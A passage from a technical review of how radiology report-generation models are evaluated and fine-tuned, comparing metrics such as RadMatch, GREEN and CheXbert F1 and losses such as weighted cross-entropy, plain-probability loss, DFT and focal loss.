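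On ReXVal, a newer metric agrees with radiologists almost as closely as they agree with one another. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to extract the findings from both reports, match them and grade each difference by its clinical significance. The table compares its agreement with radiologists to that of older metrics, including *CRIMSON* (2026), which weights errors by severity. The ReXVal figures come from Corbière and colleagues. The second column uses RadEvalExpert, a set of 624 reports written by three models, and its figures come from Xu and colleagues, except for RadMatch's. Higher is better throughout.

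| Metric | τ on ReXVal (all errors) | τ on RadEvalExpert (significant errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 | – |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | – |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| RadCliQ | – | 0.11 |
| ROUGE | – | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | – | 0.03 |
| RadGraph F1 | – | 0.01 |
| BLEU | – | −0.03 |
| CheXbert F1 | – | −0.07 |

The figures from ROUGE to BLEU are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and CheXbert F1 tended slightly to give higher scores to reports with more errors. GREEN's 0.18 means it ordered only about 59% of pairs as the radiologists did. The values may be low partly because the second column compares reports on different patients, and a very ill patient gives a model more chances to make mistakes. When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same study, BERTScore reached 0.16 and BLEU 0.15, while GREEN was still the best of the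 metrics they tested, at 0.20. The candidates in ReXVal were also real reports from a training set, which may be easier to score than a model's output.

Developers have an interest in their own metric, but a paper about a competing method supports RadMatch's lead. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) compared the two on 200 pairs of reports from RadEvalExpert and found a τ of 0.45 for RadMatch and 0.32 for its own method. RadMatch's division into steps produces a record that a radiologist can check, but it does not seem to explain the metric's accuracy. When Corbière and colleagues simply asked the same language model to count the significant errors, the agreement on ReXVal was 0.81.

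Metrics and radiologists still disagree partly because radiologists disagree with each other about which mistakes matter. Corbière and colleagues had pairs of radiologists mark errors in 300 CT reports. The readers' error counts agreed with a τ of 0.69, but the τ for significant errors was only 0.40. *RadSEM* (2026) adds that error counts depend on how the readers divide a report into findings.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to the scores

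Wu and colleagues provide a small test of whether wording and clinical content improve together. They fine-tuned two medical VLMs, QoQ-Med and LLaVA-Med, on 1,000 reports from each of two chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, as a baseline for the weighted loss they propose. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. The table gives the scores, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

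| Test set and model | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, QoQ-Med | 84.2 → 86.5 | 36.5 → 34.1 | 8.6 → 14.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med | 84.1 → 86.8 | 34.2 → 25.9 | 11.3 → 16.9 |
| CheXpert Plus, QoQ-Med | 84.6 → 83.2 | 35.3 → 39.9 | 10.3 → 13.8 |
| CheXpert Plus, LLaVA-Med | 84.0 → 83.9 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 4.8 → 13.8 |

On MIMIC-CXR, both models' wording moved closer to the references while their diagnostic labels got worse. On CheXpert Plus, the labels improved, although BERTScore fell or stayed about the same. A developer who used BERTScore to judge these models' diagnoses would have been misled on both datasets. But RadGraph F1 rose in all four cases, so the results don't show that cross-entropy fine-tuning generally harms clinical content.

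Report length may explain part of the pattern. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med's reports were on average 27 words longer than the references on MIMIC-CXR and 15 words shorter on CheXpert Plus. A longer report mentions more findings, which can raise recall. If fine-tuning brought the lengths closer to the references', it would have removed findings on MIMIC-CXR and added them on CheXpert Plus. Wu and colleagues do not give the lengths after QLoRA, so this is only a guess.

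They also don't report any loss values. Fine-tuning presumably lowered the loss on the 1,000 training reports, but the loss on the test reports could have risen or fallen. The fall in CheXbert F1 also calls for some caution, because that metric agreed least with radiologists in the RadEvalExpert comparison.

Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) used far more data in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on 120,000 image-report pairs. BLEU-2 rose about fivefold, from 4.4 to 22.0, while RadGraph F1 rose from 10.8 to 16.9. Musinguzi and colleagues describe the result as strong in wording and weak in clinical facts.

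They then fine-tuned the model on 13,000 examples in which a description of each region of the chest came before the report. BLEU-2 dropped to 14.9, which they attribute to shorter reports, and RadGraph F1 rose to 20.4. Both stages used the same cross-entropy loss. Changing the training examples was enough to lower the wording score and raise the clinical one, so a weak clinical score after SFT is not necessarily caused by the loss function.

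Gundersen and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen3-VL model on a still larger dataset of more than a million image-text pairs about chest X-rays, including reports, labels and bounding boxes. Every score improved. BERTScore rose from 42.0 to 53.3, micro-averaged CheXbert F1 from 35.3 to 49.0, RadGraph F1 from 10.8 to 19.0 and GREEN from 21.9 to 29.1. The model's reports were still far from reliable, since a GREEN score of 29% means about 2.4 significant errors for every matched finding.

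Corbière and colleagues compared models with a fixed template report describing a normal patient. On MIMIC-CXR, the template made 2.53 significant errors per report, and the best of ten chest X-ray models made 2.08. Only three of the ten were clearly better than the template. On CT scans, 38 of the 41 combinations of model and dataset were clearly worse than the template, because the models reported more false significant findings than correct ones.

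Some of the invented findings show how little the models relied on the image. Merlin, a CT model, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the scans whose reference described a prostate. The comparison includes models trained in various ways, so it does not isolate the effect of cross-entropy. It also counts a finding as invented if the reference does not mention it. Some of those findings may be acceptable, but on two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of them would have to be acceptable for even the best-placed model to match the template.

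### Validation loss and accuracy

Developers usually monitor the validation loss, which is the cross-entropy on examples kept out of training. It predicts accuracy well when the models differ greatly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared language models of several sizes, pretrained with different methods for getting more out of limited data. Their mean accuracy on five benchmarks fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. For harder tasks such as mathematics and programming, which models of that size rarely get right, the paper measured the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. It found a similar curve, which shows that validation loss predicts this other loss but not whether it predicts accuracy on those tasks.

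Loss is a less reliable guide to which model is more accurate when the models' losses are similar. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model. All seven that used data augmentation had lower loss and higher mean accuracy than the baseline, which scored 41.0%, but the version with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and scores on individual benchmarks varied a lot at this model size.

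For models that process images, loss and correctness agree moderately. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) measured loss on image captions before fine-tuning and accuracy on questions about everyday pictures afterwards. Models with a lower caption loss tended to answer more accurately. Repeating one configuration with a different random seed changed the scores by less than 1%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the models that didn't fit this pattern.

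*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) fine-tuned a VLM for damage assessment on 1,000 to 4,000 examples, which is closer to what a developer does when adapting a VLM to a specialised task. Between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, the validation loss fell from 3.135 to 3.073 and the outputs became 5.5% more similar in meaning to the references, so the two measures agreed. At 4,000 examples the loss reached its lowest value, 3.067, but the share of outputs rated "Good" fell sharply and the share rated "Poor" grew. The last fall in loss was only 0.2%, too small to be a useful guide. The paper also compares datasets of different sizes, so its results don't show how loss and correctness change between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) within a single run.

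A high validation loss can also accompany good accuracy. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text classifier, on yes-or-no questions for ten epochs (passes through the data). In one run, the model answered 80.2% of the held-out questions correctly, but its cross-entropy was 1.25. Assigning each answer a probability of 0.5 every time would give a cross-entropy of only 0.69. The model's loss was higher because it was far too confident when it was wrong. If the right answers added nothing to the loss, the wrong ones would have an average loss of 6.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2% for the correct answer. In another run, accuracy and loss were both slightly higher, at 80.6% and 1.30.

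A developer who wants correct answers and does not need well-calibrated probabilities would do better to choose a checkpoint by scoring generated answers, but the checkpoint chosen then depends on which score is used. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tracked models that match pictures to text rather than generate text. In one run on bird photographs, retrieval by species name on the training dataset was best at epoch 60. Retrieval from a description without the name, tested on species absent from that dataset, peaked at about epoch 20 and then declined.

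## Does it help to give important words more weight?

Averaging the loss over all tokens hides mistakes in the few words that decide whether a report is right. Researchers have tried giving those words more weight for eye-scan and chest X-ray reports, and the clinical scores usually rose.

### Weighted cross-entropy

Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss of each token by a weight and divides the sum by the total weight:

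L = Σ_t w_t · (−log p_t) / Σ_t w_t

Here p_t is the probability the model gives to the reference token at position t, and w_t is that token's weight. Developers choose these token weights, which are separate from the model weights (parameters) that training adjusts. If every w_t is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean loss. Dividing by the total weight keeps the loss on the same scale whether a report contains many important words or few.

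In the earlier example with two invented models, the reference is "The OCT scan shows no drusen". Model A gives "no" a probability of 0.4 and every other word 0.9, while model B gives "no" 0.9 and every other word 0.7. If "no" and "drusen" each have a weight of 3.5 and the other four words each have a weight of 1, the total weight is 11.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary words | 0.421 | 1.427 |
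| "drusen", times 3.5 | 0.369 | 1.248 |
| "no", times 3.5 | 3.207 | 0.369 |
| Sum | 3.997 | 3.044 |
| Sum divided by 11 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Model B, which writes the correct sentence, now has the lower loss. Any weight above about 1.8 on the two words would have reversed the ranking.

The weights affect both the comparison between models and training itself. For model A, the gradient on the logit of "no" grows in size from 0.10 to 0.19, while the gradient at each ordinary word shrinks from 0.017 to 0.009. A model that cannot learn everything is then more likely to learn the important words.

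Weighting can also change which probabilities minimise the loss. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved that when each token has a fixed weight, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to each token's frequency in the data times its weight. The paper's weights come from a second copy of the language model, but the same derivation works for weights set by a list of words. Suppose 60% of experts would write "fibrosis" at some point in a report and 40% would write "atrophy". If "fibrosis" has a weight of 1 and "atrophy" a weight of 3.5, the products are 0.6 and 1.4, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "atrophy" a probability of about 70%. Greedy decoding would then write the less common answer. When the competing words have equal weights, the best probabilities are the same as under ordinary cross-entropy.

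### Eye-scan reports

Weers and colleagues tested weighting on the RetinaVLM data with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They listed 34 quantitative words, such as "no", "several" and "thick", and 22 diagnostic words, such as "drusen", "fluid" and "late". If the tokenizer splits a listed word, each piece gets the extra weight.

The training set contained 915,229 question-answer pairs, made from tabular records of 41,926 scans and detailed reports on 295. Weers and colleagues trained models on 1% to 100% of it and tested them on 86 detailed reports. They used macro-averaged F1 to score the models' answers on disease stage, in four categories, and on the presence or absence of eight biomarkers, such as drusen or fluid beneath the retina.

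| Share of training data | Stage, standard | Stage, weighted | Biomarkers, standard | Biomarkers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.308 | 0.348 | 0.232 | 0.230 |
| 3% | 0.337 | 0.358 | 0.289 | 0.304 |
| 10% | 0.422 | 0.490 | 0.329 | 0.348 |
| 30% | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.336 | 0.413 |
| 100% | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.385 | 0.429 |

Weighting raised nine of the ten scores. For staging, a weighted model trained on 10% of the data did slightly better than a standard model trained on all of it. For biomarkers, the weighted model needed 30% of the data to beat the standard model trained on all of it.

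The size of the gain is uncertain because there are only 86 test reports. If the score were plain accuracy, the improvement from 0.481 to 0.573 would amount to about eight reports. The score is macro F1, which is less stable than accuracy because a rare stage counts as much as a common one. The weighted staging score fell slightly when the data increased from 10% to 30%, which is probably noise. The consistent direction of the ten comparisons is better evidence than any single difference, although all ten use the same 86 reports.

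The weighted method also had more chances to find a good configuration, because it had an extra parameter to tune. Weers and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method, but for the weighted runs they combined each rate with three weights (2, 3.5 and 6), giving twelve settings instead of four. They chose among the settings by cross-validation and kept the test reports separate, so they could not tune directly on the test set.

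Both lists helped at every data size, and the diagnostic list was particularly effective. It includes the words that name the disease stages ("healthy", "early", "intermediate", "late", "wet" and "dry"), so training gives more weight to the words that the staging test scores. Those words decide the diagnosis, but a better staging score doesn't show that the rest of the report improved. "Fibrosis" is on neither list, although it is one of the eight biomarkers in the test.

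### Chest X-ray reports and the stop token

DIVE, a method by Wu and colleagues, gives extra weight to words that describe disease and to the stop token. For LLaVA-Med, disease words have a weight of 8 and the stop token has a weight of 5. For QoQ-Med, disease words have a weight of 3. To find the disease words, the software looks up the disease labels of each training report and marks the phrases listed for those labels. For pleural effusion, the list includes "trace effusion" and "blunting of the costophrenic angle".

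Suppose a 60-token report has five disease tokens, one stop token and 54 ordinary tokens. With equal weights, the ordinary tokens have 90% of the total weight, the disease tokens 8% and the stop token 2%. With DIVE's weights, the total is 54 + 40 + 5 = 99, so the shares become 55%, 40% and 5%. Wu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in the CheXpert Plus training reports. These shares overstate the influence of template words, because their gradients are mostly small.

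DIVE differs from ordinary fine-tuning in two other ways. It freezes the original model and adds small adapters, networks that adjust the model's internal state according to what the model has processed so far. It also trains the adapters to imitate the predictions that the same model makes when its prompt includes example reports. Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to LLaVA-Med, with these results in percent:

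| Version | CheXpert Plus: CheXbert F1 | CheXpert Plus: RadGraph F1 | MIMIC-CXR: CheXbert F1 | MIMIC-CXR: RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.6 | 4.8 | 34.2 | 11.3 |
| With adapters | 23.3 | 15.4 | 28.8 | 19.5 |
| Plus weight on disease words | 33.5 | 15.2 | 33.7 | 22.0 |
| Plus stop token, weight 1 | 35.4 | 15.4 | 32.9 | 17.9 |
| Stop token's weight raised to 5 | 43.6 | 16.9 | 37.4 | 18.1 |

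The adapters produced most of the gain in RadGraph F1 but lowered CheXbert F1. The weights then raised CheXbert F1 on both datasets, by 20 points on CheXpert Plus and 9 on MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 was highest before the stop token was added to the loss.

Raising the stop token's weight from 1 to 5 lengthened the average report on CheXpert Plus from 34 words to 45, which matches the references. On MIMIC-CXR it shortened the average report from 75 words to 46, about five fewer than the references, and the share of reports more than five words shorter than their references grew from 9% to 45%. CheXbert F1 rose on both datasets, so the improvement cannot come only from longer reports that mention more findings.

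A separate test on CheXpert Plus gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of weighting. With the adapters and the imitation in place, switching from equal token weights to the full method's weights raised CheXbert F1 from 30.7 to 43.6, but RadGraph F1 only from 14.7 to 16.9. When Wu and colleagues kept the weights but used static adapters, which do not respond to the model's current state, CheXbert F1 was only 26.8. The weights therefore helped in combination with DIVE's adapters. The experiments don't show how much they would add to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, because the QLoRA baseline used equal weights.

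The size of the weight matters too. With the stop token's weight fixed at 5, CheXbert F1 was 27.8 when disease words had a weight of 1, 40.5 at a weight of 3 and 43.6 at 8, but it fell to 39.0 at 10. Small differences between settings mean little, since two runs that apparently used the same weights, 8 and 1, scored 35.4 and 37.8.

On MIMIC-CXR, one of the two datasets, putting eight example reports in LLaVA-Med's prompt gave better diagnostic labels than DIVE, with no additional training. CheXbert F1 was 41.9, compared with 37.4 for DIVE, although RadGraph F1 was lower. The longer prompt means each report takes more compute to generate.

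### More weight for rare diseases

A loss that gives all disease words the same weight still favours common diseases, because they appear in more reports. *SURE-Med* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights whole sentences by how rare their diseases are. CheXbert first marks the diseases a sentence reports as present or possible. The rarest of these determines the sentence's initial weight, which is 1 if the disease occurs at least 20,000 times in the training set, 1.5 if it occurs between 8,000 and 20,000 times, and 2 if it occurs less often.

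The method rescales these values to 0.55, 0.775 and 1, then adds the weighted loss to the ordinary one. If it multiplies the weighted loss by 2 before adding it, as the paper's settings suggest, each token has 3 times its ordinary weight in a sentence about a rare disease and 2.1 times in a sentence about a common one. The rescaling limits the size of the updates, because large updates could make training unstable.

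On MIMIC-CXR, adding this loss to the rest of the system raised recall from 0.425 to 0.516, lowered precision from 0.540 to 0.527, and raised F1 from 0.475 to 0.521. The model missed fewer findings, but a slightly larger share of the findings it reported were wrong.

Hu and colleagues' result predicts this pattern. If sentences that report a disease have extra weight and sentences that rule one out do not, the best model reports diseases more often than the experts do. Suppose the model must choose between a word that begins a positive finding, with weight w, and one that begins a negative finding, with weight 1. Greedy decoding picks the positive finding if more than 1/(1 + w) of experts would report it. That threshold is 50% with equal weights and 25% with a weight of 3. A lower threshold may be reasonable when a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, but a developer should then choose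 the weight based on that trade-off.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether rarity itself mattered by comparing their rarity-based weights with a version that gave every disease the maximum weight. The rarity-based weights more than doubled F1 for some rare labels, including consolidation. They had little effect on common labels such as an enlarged heart, though results for a few got slightly worse.

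### Lists, rarity or a classifier

A word list is easy to inspect and needs no additional model, but someone has to write it, and it misses unexpected phrasing. In *LLM-RG4*, a paper on chest X-ray reports, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared keywords with a trained classifier for detecting mentions of earlier procedures in 200 reports. Keywords found only 14% of the mentions, while the classifier found 79% with slightly better precision. Keywords did almost as well as the classifier at detecting comparisons with earlier scans, for which radiologists use more predictable language.

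Rarity is easy to compute for any dataset. One common measure, TF-IDF, gives a high score to words that are frequent in one report but rare in others. But TF-IDF would give "no" a low score because the word appears in nearly every report, even though it can reverse a diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues use a classifier's gradients to choose weights for their own model. The classifier, CheXbert, assigns disease labels to the reference report, and Integrated Gradients estimates how much each token contributed to each positive or uncertain label. If any token in a sentence scores above a threshold, the whole sentence gets a weight of 1.75. Weighting the whole sentence makes small errors in the token scores matter less.

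This weighting raised CheXbert F1 from 0.556 to 0.585, averaged over four kinds of input, but BLEU-4 fell from 0.205 to 0.199. The training set had more than 400,000 examples, so weighting can help even when data are plentiful. As the weight increased, F1 rose and then levelled off, and very high weights slightly reduced BLEU-4.

Gradients seem to pick out diagnostic words better than rarity does. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use token weights inside reinforcement learning. They masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens in 10,000 generated reports. CheXbert's diagnoses changed at a rate of 32.7% when tokens were ranked by gradients, 25.6% when they were ranked by TF-IDF, which favours rarer words, and 16.4% when they were chosen at random. *HERO* (2026), another reinforcement learning method,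 combines TF-IDF with a list of disease terms.

The masking test favours gradients because they come from CheXbert, which was also used to score the result. The gains that Wang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues report have the same problem, since CheXbert was used both to select the sentences to emphasise and to score the reports. CheXbert F1 showed no useful agreement with radiologists in the RadEvalExpert comparison, so some of these gains may come from matching CheXbert more closely without improving the reports. This may also explain why DIVE's weights, which cover the same 14 disease categories as CheXbert, improved CheXbert F1 far more than RadGraph F1.

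*Seeing the Image* (2024) proposes weighting each token by how much the model's prediction for it changes when the image input is changed. A word whose probability depends strongly on the image gets more weight than one that the preceding text makes obvious. This is meant to discourage the model from answering without using the scan. But if a model has not yet learned to detect drusen, changing the image would have little effect on its prediction of the word "no", so the method could give too little weight to the words that most need training.

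### What weighting leaves unchanged

Lists of disease terms often put the weight on the wrong words. "There is a small effusion" and "There is no effusion" first differ at "a" and "no". The list that Wu and colleagues use contains "small effusion" and "effusion", but neither "a" nor "no" on its own. By the time the model reaches "effusion", the earlier word has already determined whether the sentence reports fluid. Weers and colleagues list "no", but not "without" or "absent", and their loss would give "no" the same weight in "no drusen" as in "no earlier scan for comparison".

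Weighting also still trains the model to reproduce one particular wording. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weight changes how strongly training pushes the model towards the reference token, but only a negative weight can reverse the push. Suppose the model is about to write "The OCT scan shows an absence of drusen", which is correct, while the reference has "no drusen". Training raises the probability of "no" and lowers that of "an". A weight of 3.5 on "no" makes this push 3.5 times as strong, before the division by the total weight, so the loss penalises a correct paraphrase more heavily than it would without weighting.

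Developers also have to choose new weights for each task. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that predefined ideas of which tokens matter make training sensitive to the dataset and may not carry over to other tasks. The weights in these medical experiments range from 1.75 to 8, and Wu and colleagues used different values for two models trained on the same reports.

Weighted cross-entropy still relies on teacher forcing, so it doesn't address exposure bias. If a model infers the disease stage from the expert's findings instead of the scan, giving the stage word more weight may only reinforce this.

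## Does another function of the token probability work better?

Cross-entropy takes minus the logarithm of each reference token's probability. Other functions also fall as the probability rises, but they divide the training signal differently between likely and unlikely tokens. Unlike weights chosen by meaning, these functions need no list of important words. Some have produced large gains on mathematics in text-only tests, but they can also keep a model from learning things to which it initially gave a low probability.

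### From the logarithm to the plain probability

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared losses from the family

f_a(p) = (1 − p^a) / a

where p is the probability of the reference token and a is a positive number that the developer chooses. At a = 1 this is 1 − p, the plain-probability loss. As a approaches 0, p^a approaches 1 + a log p, so the loss approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy.

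The chain rule gives the gradient on the reference token's logit, z. The derivative of f_a with respect to p is −p^(a−1), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

∂f_a/∂z = −p^a (1 − p)

The size of this gradient, p^a(1 − p), measures how strongly training pulls the token up.

| Probability of the reference token | Cross-entropy (a → 0) | Plain probability (a = 1) | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
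| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | almost 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.030 |

Cross-entropy's gradient with respect to a token's logit is largest when the model gives that token a low probability. With the plain-probability loss, the gradient is five times larger for a token with a probability of 0.6 than for one with 0.05. It peaks at a probability of 0.5, and with a = 10 the peak moves to 0.91.

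The plain-probability loss is not a proper scoring rule. In the earlier example, 80% of experts would write "no drusen" and 20% "multiple drusen". If the model gives "no" a probability of q and "multiple" the rest, its expected loss is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of "no" towards 1 instead of 0.8. Greedy decoding would choose "no" in either case, but the model's probabilities would no longer show how much experts disagree.

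The plain-probability loss also ranks the two models in the earlier example incorrectly. Model A wrongly wrote "multiple drusen" but had a lower cross-entropy than model B, which wrote the correct sentence. Model A's total plain-probability loss is lower too, at 1.1 compared with 1.6 for model B.

### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

Li and colleagues chose three main tasks according to how well pretrained models already predicted the reference answers. Before fine-tuning, the models gave reference tokens a mean probability of 0.76 to 0.81 in maths, 0.50 to 0.59 in medical reasoning, and 0.01 to 0.07 in puzzles where the model must identify a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The training sets contained 67,000 maths solutions, 23,000 medical examples and 40,000 puzzles.

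For mathematics, they also tested cross-entropy with a cutoff, which ignores every reference token whose probability is below 0.2. The table gives average accuracy in percent for some of the models. For the puzzles, the figure is the share of exact matches.

| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Plain probability | Cross-entropy with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
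| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 | – |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | – |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | – |

On mathematics, the cutoff worked about as well as the plain-probability loss, which suggests that the unlikely tokens caused the harm. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, most of the harm came from the least likely 10% of tokens.

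On medical reasoning, Li and colleagues consider the average differences between the losses to be within statistical variation, and they expect better data to help more than a different loss. Differences on some individual tests were larger and went in opposite directions. With Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy led by 10 points on one set of clinical questions, while the plain-probability loss led by 13 points on the medical part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

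Training with the plain-probability loss made the models worse at the puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B's score for how closely its spelling resembled the right answer fell from 44.9 to 10.2, whereas cross-entropy raised it to 82.5.

### Prior knowledge and noisy references

Li and colleagues explain these results by a "model-capability continuum", which ranks tasks by how much the model learned about them in pretraining. When it learned a lot, an unlikely token in a reference answer is often an arbitrary choice of words or a mistake, so learning to reproduce it helps little. The model has to learn the unlikely tokens on tasks that pretraining barely covered.

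Tests outside the three main tasks fit this account. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions, the plain-probability version beat the cross-entropy version in 42% of comparisons scored by an automatic judge at 3 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. Cross-entropy was better in every case for seven languages that are rare in training data, including Wolof and Zulu.

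In the theory's simplified model of training, the plain-probability loss reduces mistakes faster than cross-entropy only if the pretrained model is strong and enough reference tokens are wrong. Cross-entropy is faster on every token whose reference is right.

An experiment with multiple-choice science questions supports this, though the effect is surprisingly large. With correct labels, Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0% after cross-entropy training and 93.4% after plain-probability training. After Li and colleagues added what they describe as small amounts of label noise, the scores were 27.0% and 91.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. A small share of random errors should not lower accuracy this much, because the correct label would still be the most common one. The gap may therefore depend on the kind of noise they used.

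### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, had already arrived at the plain-probability gradient from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores, or rewards, for its own answers. They rewrote the gradient of cross-entropy fine-tuning in that form:

∇L = −E[ (1[y = y*] / π(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

The average E is over answers y sampled from the model, π(y) is the probability the model gives to y, and 1[y = y*] is 1 if y is the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The fraction acts as a reward. A probability of 0.5 for the reference answer gives a reward of 2, while a probability of 0.01 gives a reward of 100. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards make training unstable and encourage memorisation.

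Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the probability to cancel the fraction. It does so token by token:

L = −Σ_t sg(p_t) · log p_t

The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds p_t constant when the gradient is computed. The gradient is then −p_t · ∇ log p_t, which equals −∇p_t, the gradient of 1 − p_t.

The derivation concerns whole answers, but the method works only when applied to individual tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five maths benchmarks before training and 31.6% after token-level DFT. When Wu and colleagues instead weighted each answer by its total probability, the average was 15.8%, because a long answer's probability is so small that the model learns almost nothing. The implied reward is also zero for anything other than an exact copy of the reference, even a correct paraphrase, so DFT is no closer to measuring correctness than cross-entropy is.

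DFT did worse than cross-entropy when the model had to learn facts. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, cross-entropy raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT tends to reinforce what the model already predicts.

### Length, sampling and the amount of data

Factors other than prior knowledge also affect which loss works better. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths solutions of three lengths. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

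| Average length of the training solutions | Cross-entropy | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| 426 tokens | 19.9 | 33.9 |
| 1,337 tokens | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| 9,062 tokens | 46.4 | 17.0 |

Three other models showed the same reversal, although they lost only 5 to 8 points on the longest solutions. Those solutions often switch approaches, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that are hard to predict. Yu and colleagues argue that models trained with the plain-probability loss don't learn to make these transitions or when to stop. After training on the longest solutions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29,000 tokens per answer with this loss and 14,000 with cross-entropy. But Qwen3-4B's answers became shorter, so a failure to stop can't explain every case.

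The short solutions came from NuminaMath, which Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also used for their main maths results. For Qwen2.5-7B, switching from these to medium-length solutions written by another model raised the cross-entropy score by 19 points, while keeping the short solutions and changing the loss raised it by 14. Yu and colleagues also trained for three epochs on the medium-length solutions and only one on the short ones, so the 19 points may not come from the data alone. Still, much of the gain from the new loss may come from making up for a weakness in one dataset.

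The way researchers scored the maths answers may also favour the plain-probability loss, because all three groups sampled answers at a temperature of 1. Raising a correct token's probability from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces mistakes under sampling but makes no difference under greedy decoding, which would have picked that token anyway. Consistent with this effect, Yu and colleagues found that, with medium-length solutions, the plain-probability loss raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 42.8% to 44.1% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 69.6% to 62.5%. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding for medicine and the puzzles, where the plain-probability loss had no clear advantage.

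Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the amount of data matters too. They trained Llama-2-7B on medical exam questions and measured its average accuracy on three tests, which was 31.4% before training. With 10,000 examples, cross-entropy raised accuracy to 33.4% and DFT lowered it to 29.2%. With 100,000, DFT reached 38.1% and cross-entropy 35.7%. Both runs started from the same pretrained model, so its prior knowledge cannot explain the reversal.

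Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's instability to a feedback loop. Tokens gain weight as they become more probable, which raises their probability further, so the model learns from a shrinking part of the data and drifts from its pretrained state. To counter this, they add a penalty of 0.05 times the KL divergence between the pretrained model's predictions and the current ones. This raised accuracy to 42.0% with 10,000 examples and 40.0% with 100,000. Adding a KL penalty to cross-entropy did not help.

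### Focal, Dice and Lovász losses

Earlier work on alternative losses borrowed from computer vision. Focal loss, designed for detecting objects in images, reduces the weight of predictions that are already good:

L = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 2, focal loss has a gradient with respect to the token's logit that is about seven times as large at a probability of 0.05 as at 0.6. For cross-entropy the ratio is 2.4. Focal loss therefore puts more emphasis on low-probability tokens than cross-entropy does, whereas the plain-probability loss puts less. Focal loss also ranks the two eye-scan models correctly, with a total of 0.34 for model A and 0.16 for model B, because most of model A's loss comes from the word "no".

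Dice loss comes from segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. It measures the overlap between the predictions and the correct labels:

L = 1 − 2 Σ_i p_i y_i / (Σ_i p_i² + Σ_i y_i²)

Here p_i is a predicted probability and y_i is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Every prediction appears in the same fraction, so the gradient for one token depends on the predictions for all the others. Li and colleagues point out that an isolated mistake may receive only a small correction when the overlap is already high. That would be a drawback in a report where one word reverses the diagnosis. Lovász loss is a differentiable substitute for intersection over union, the measure used for bounding boxes.

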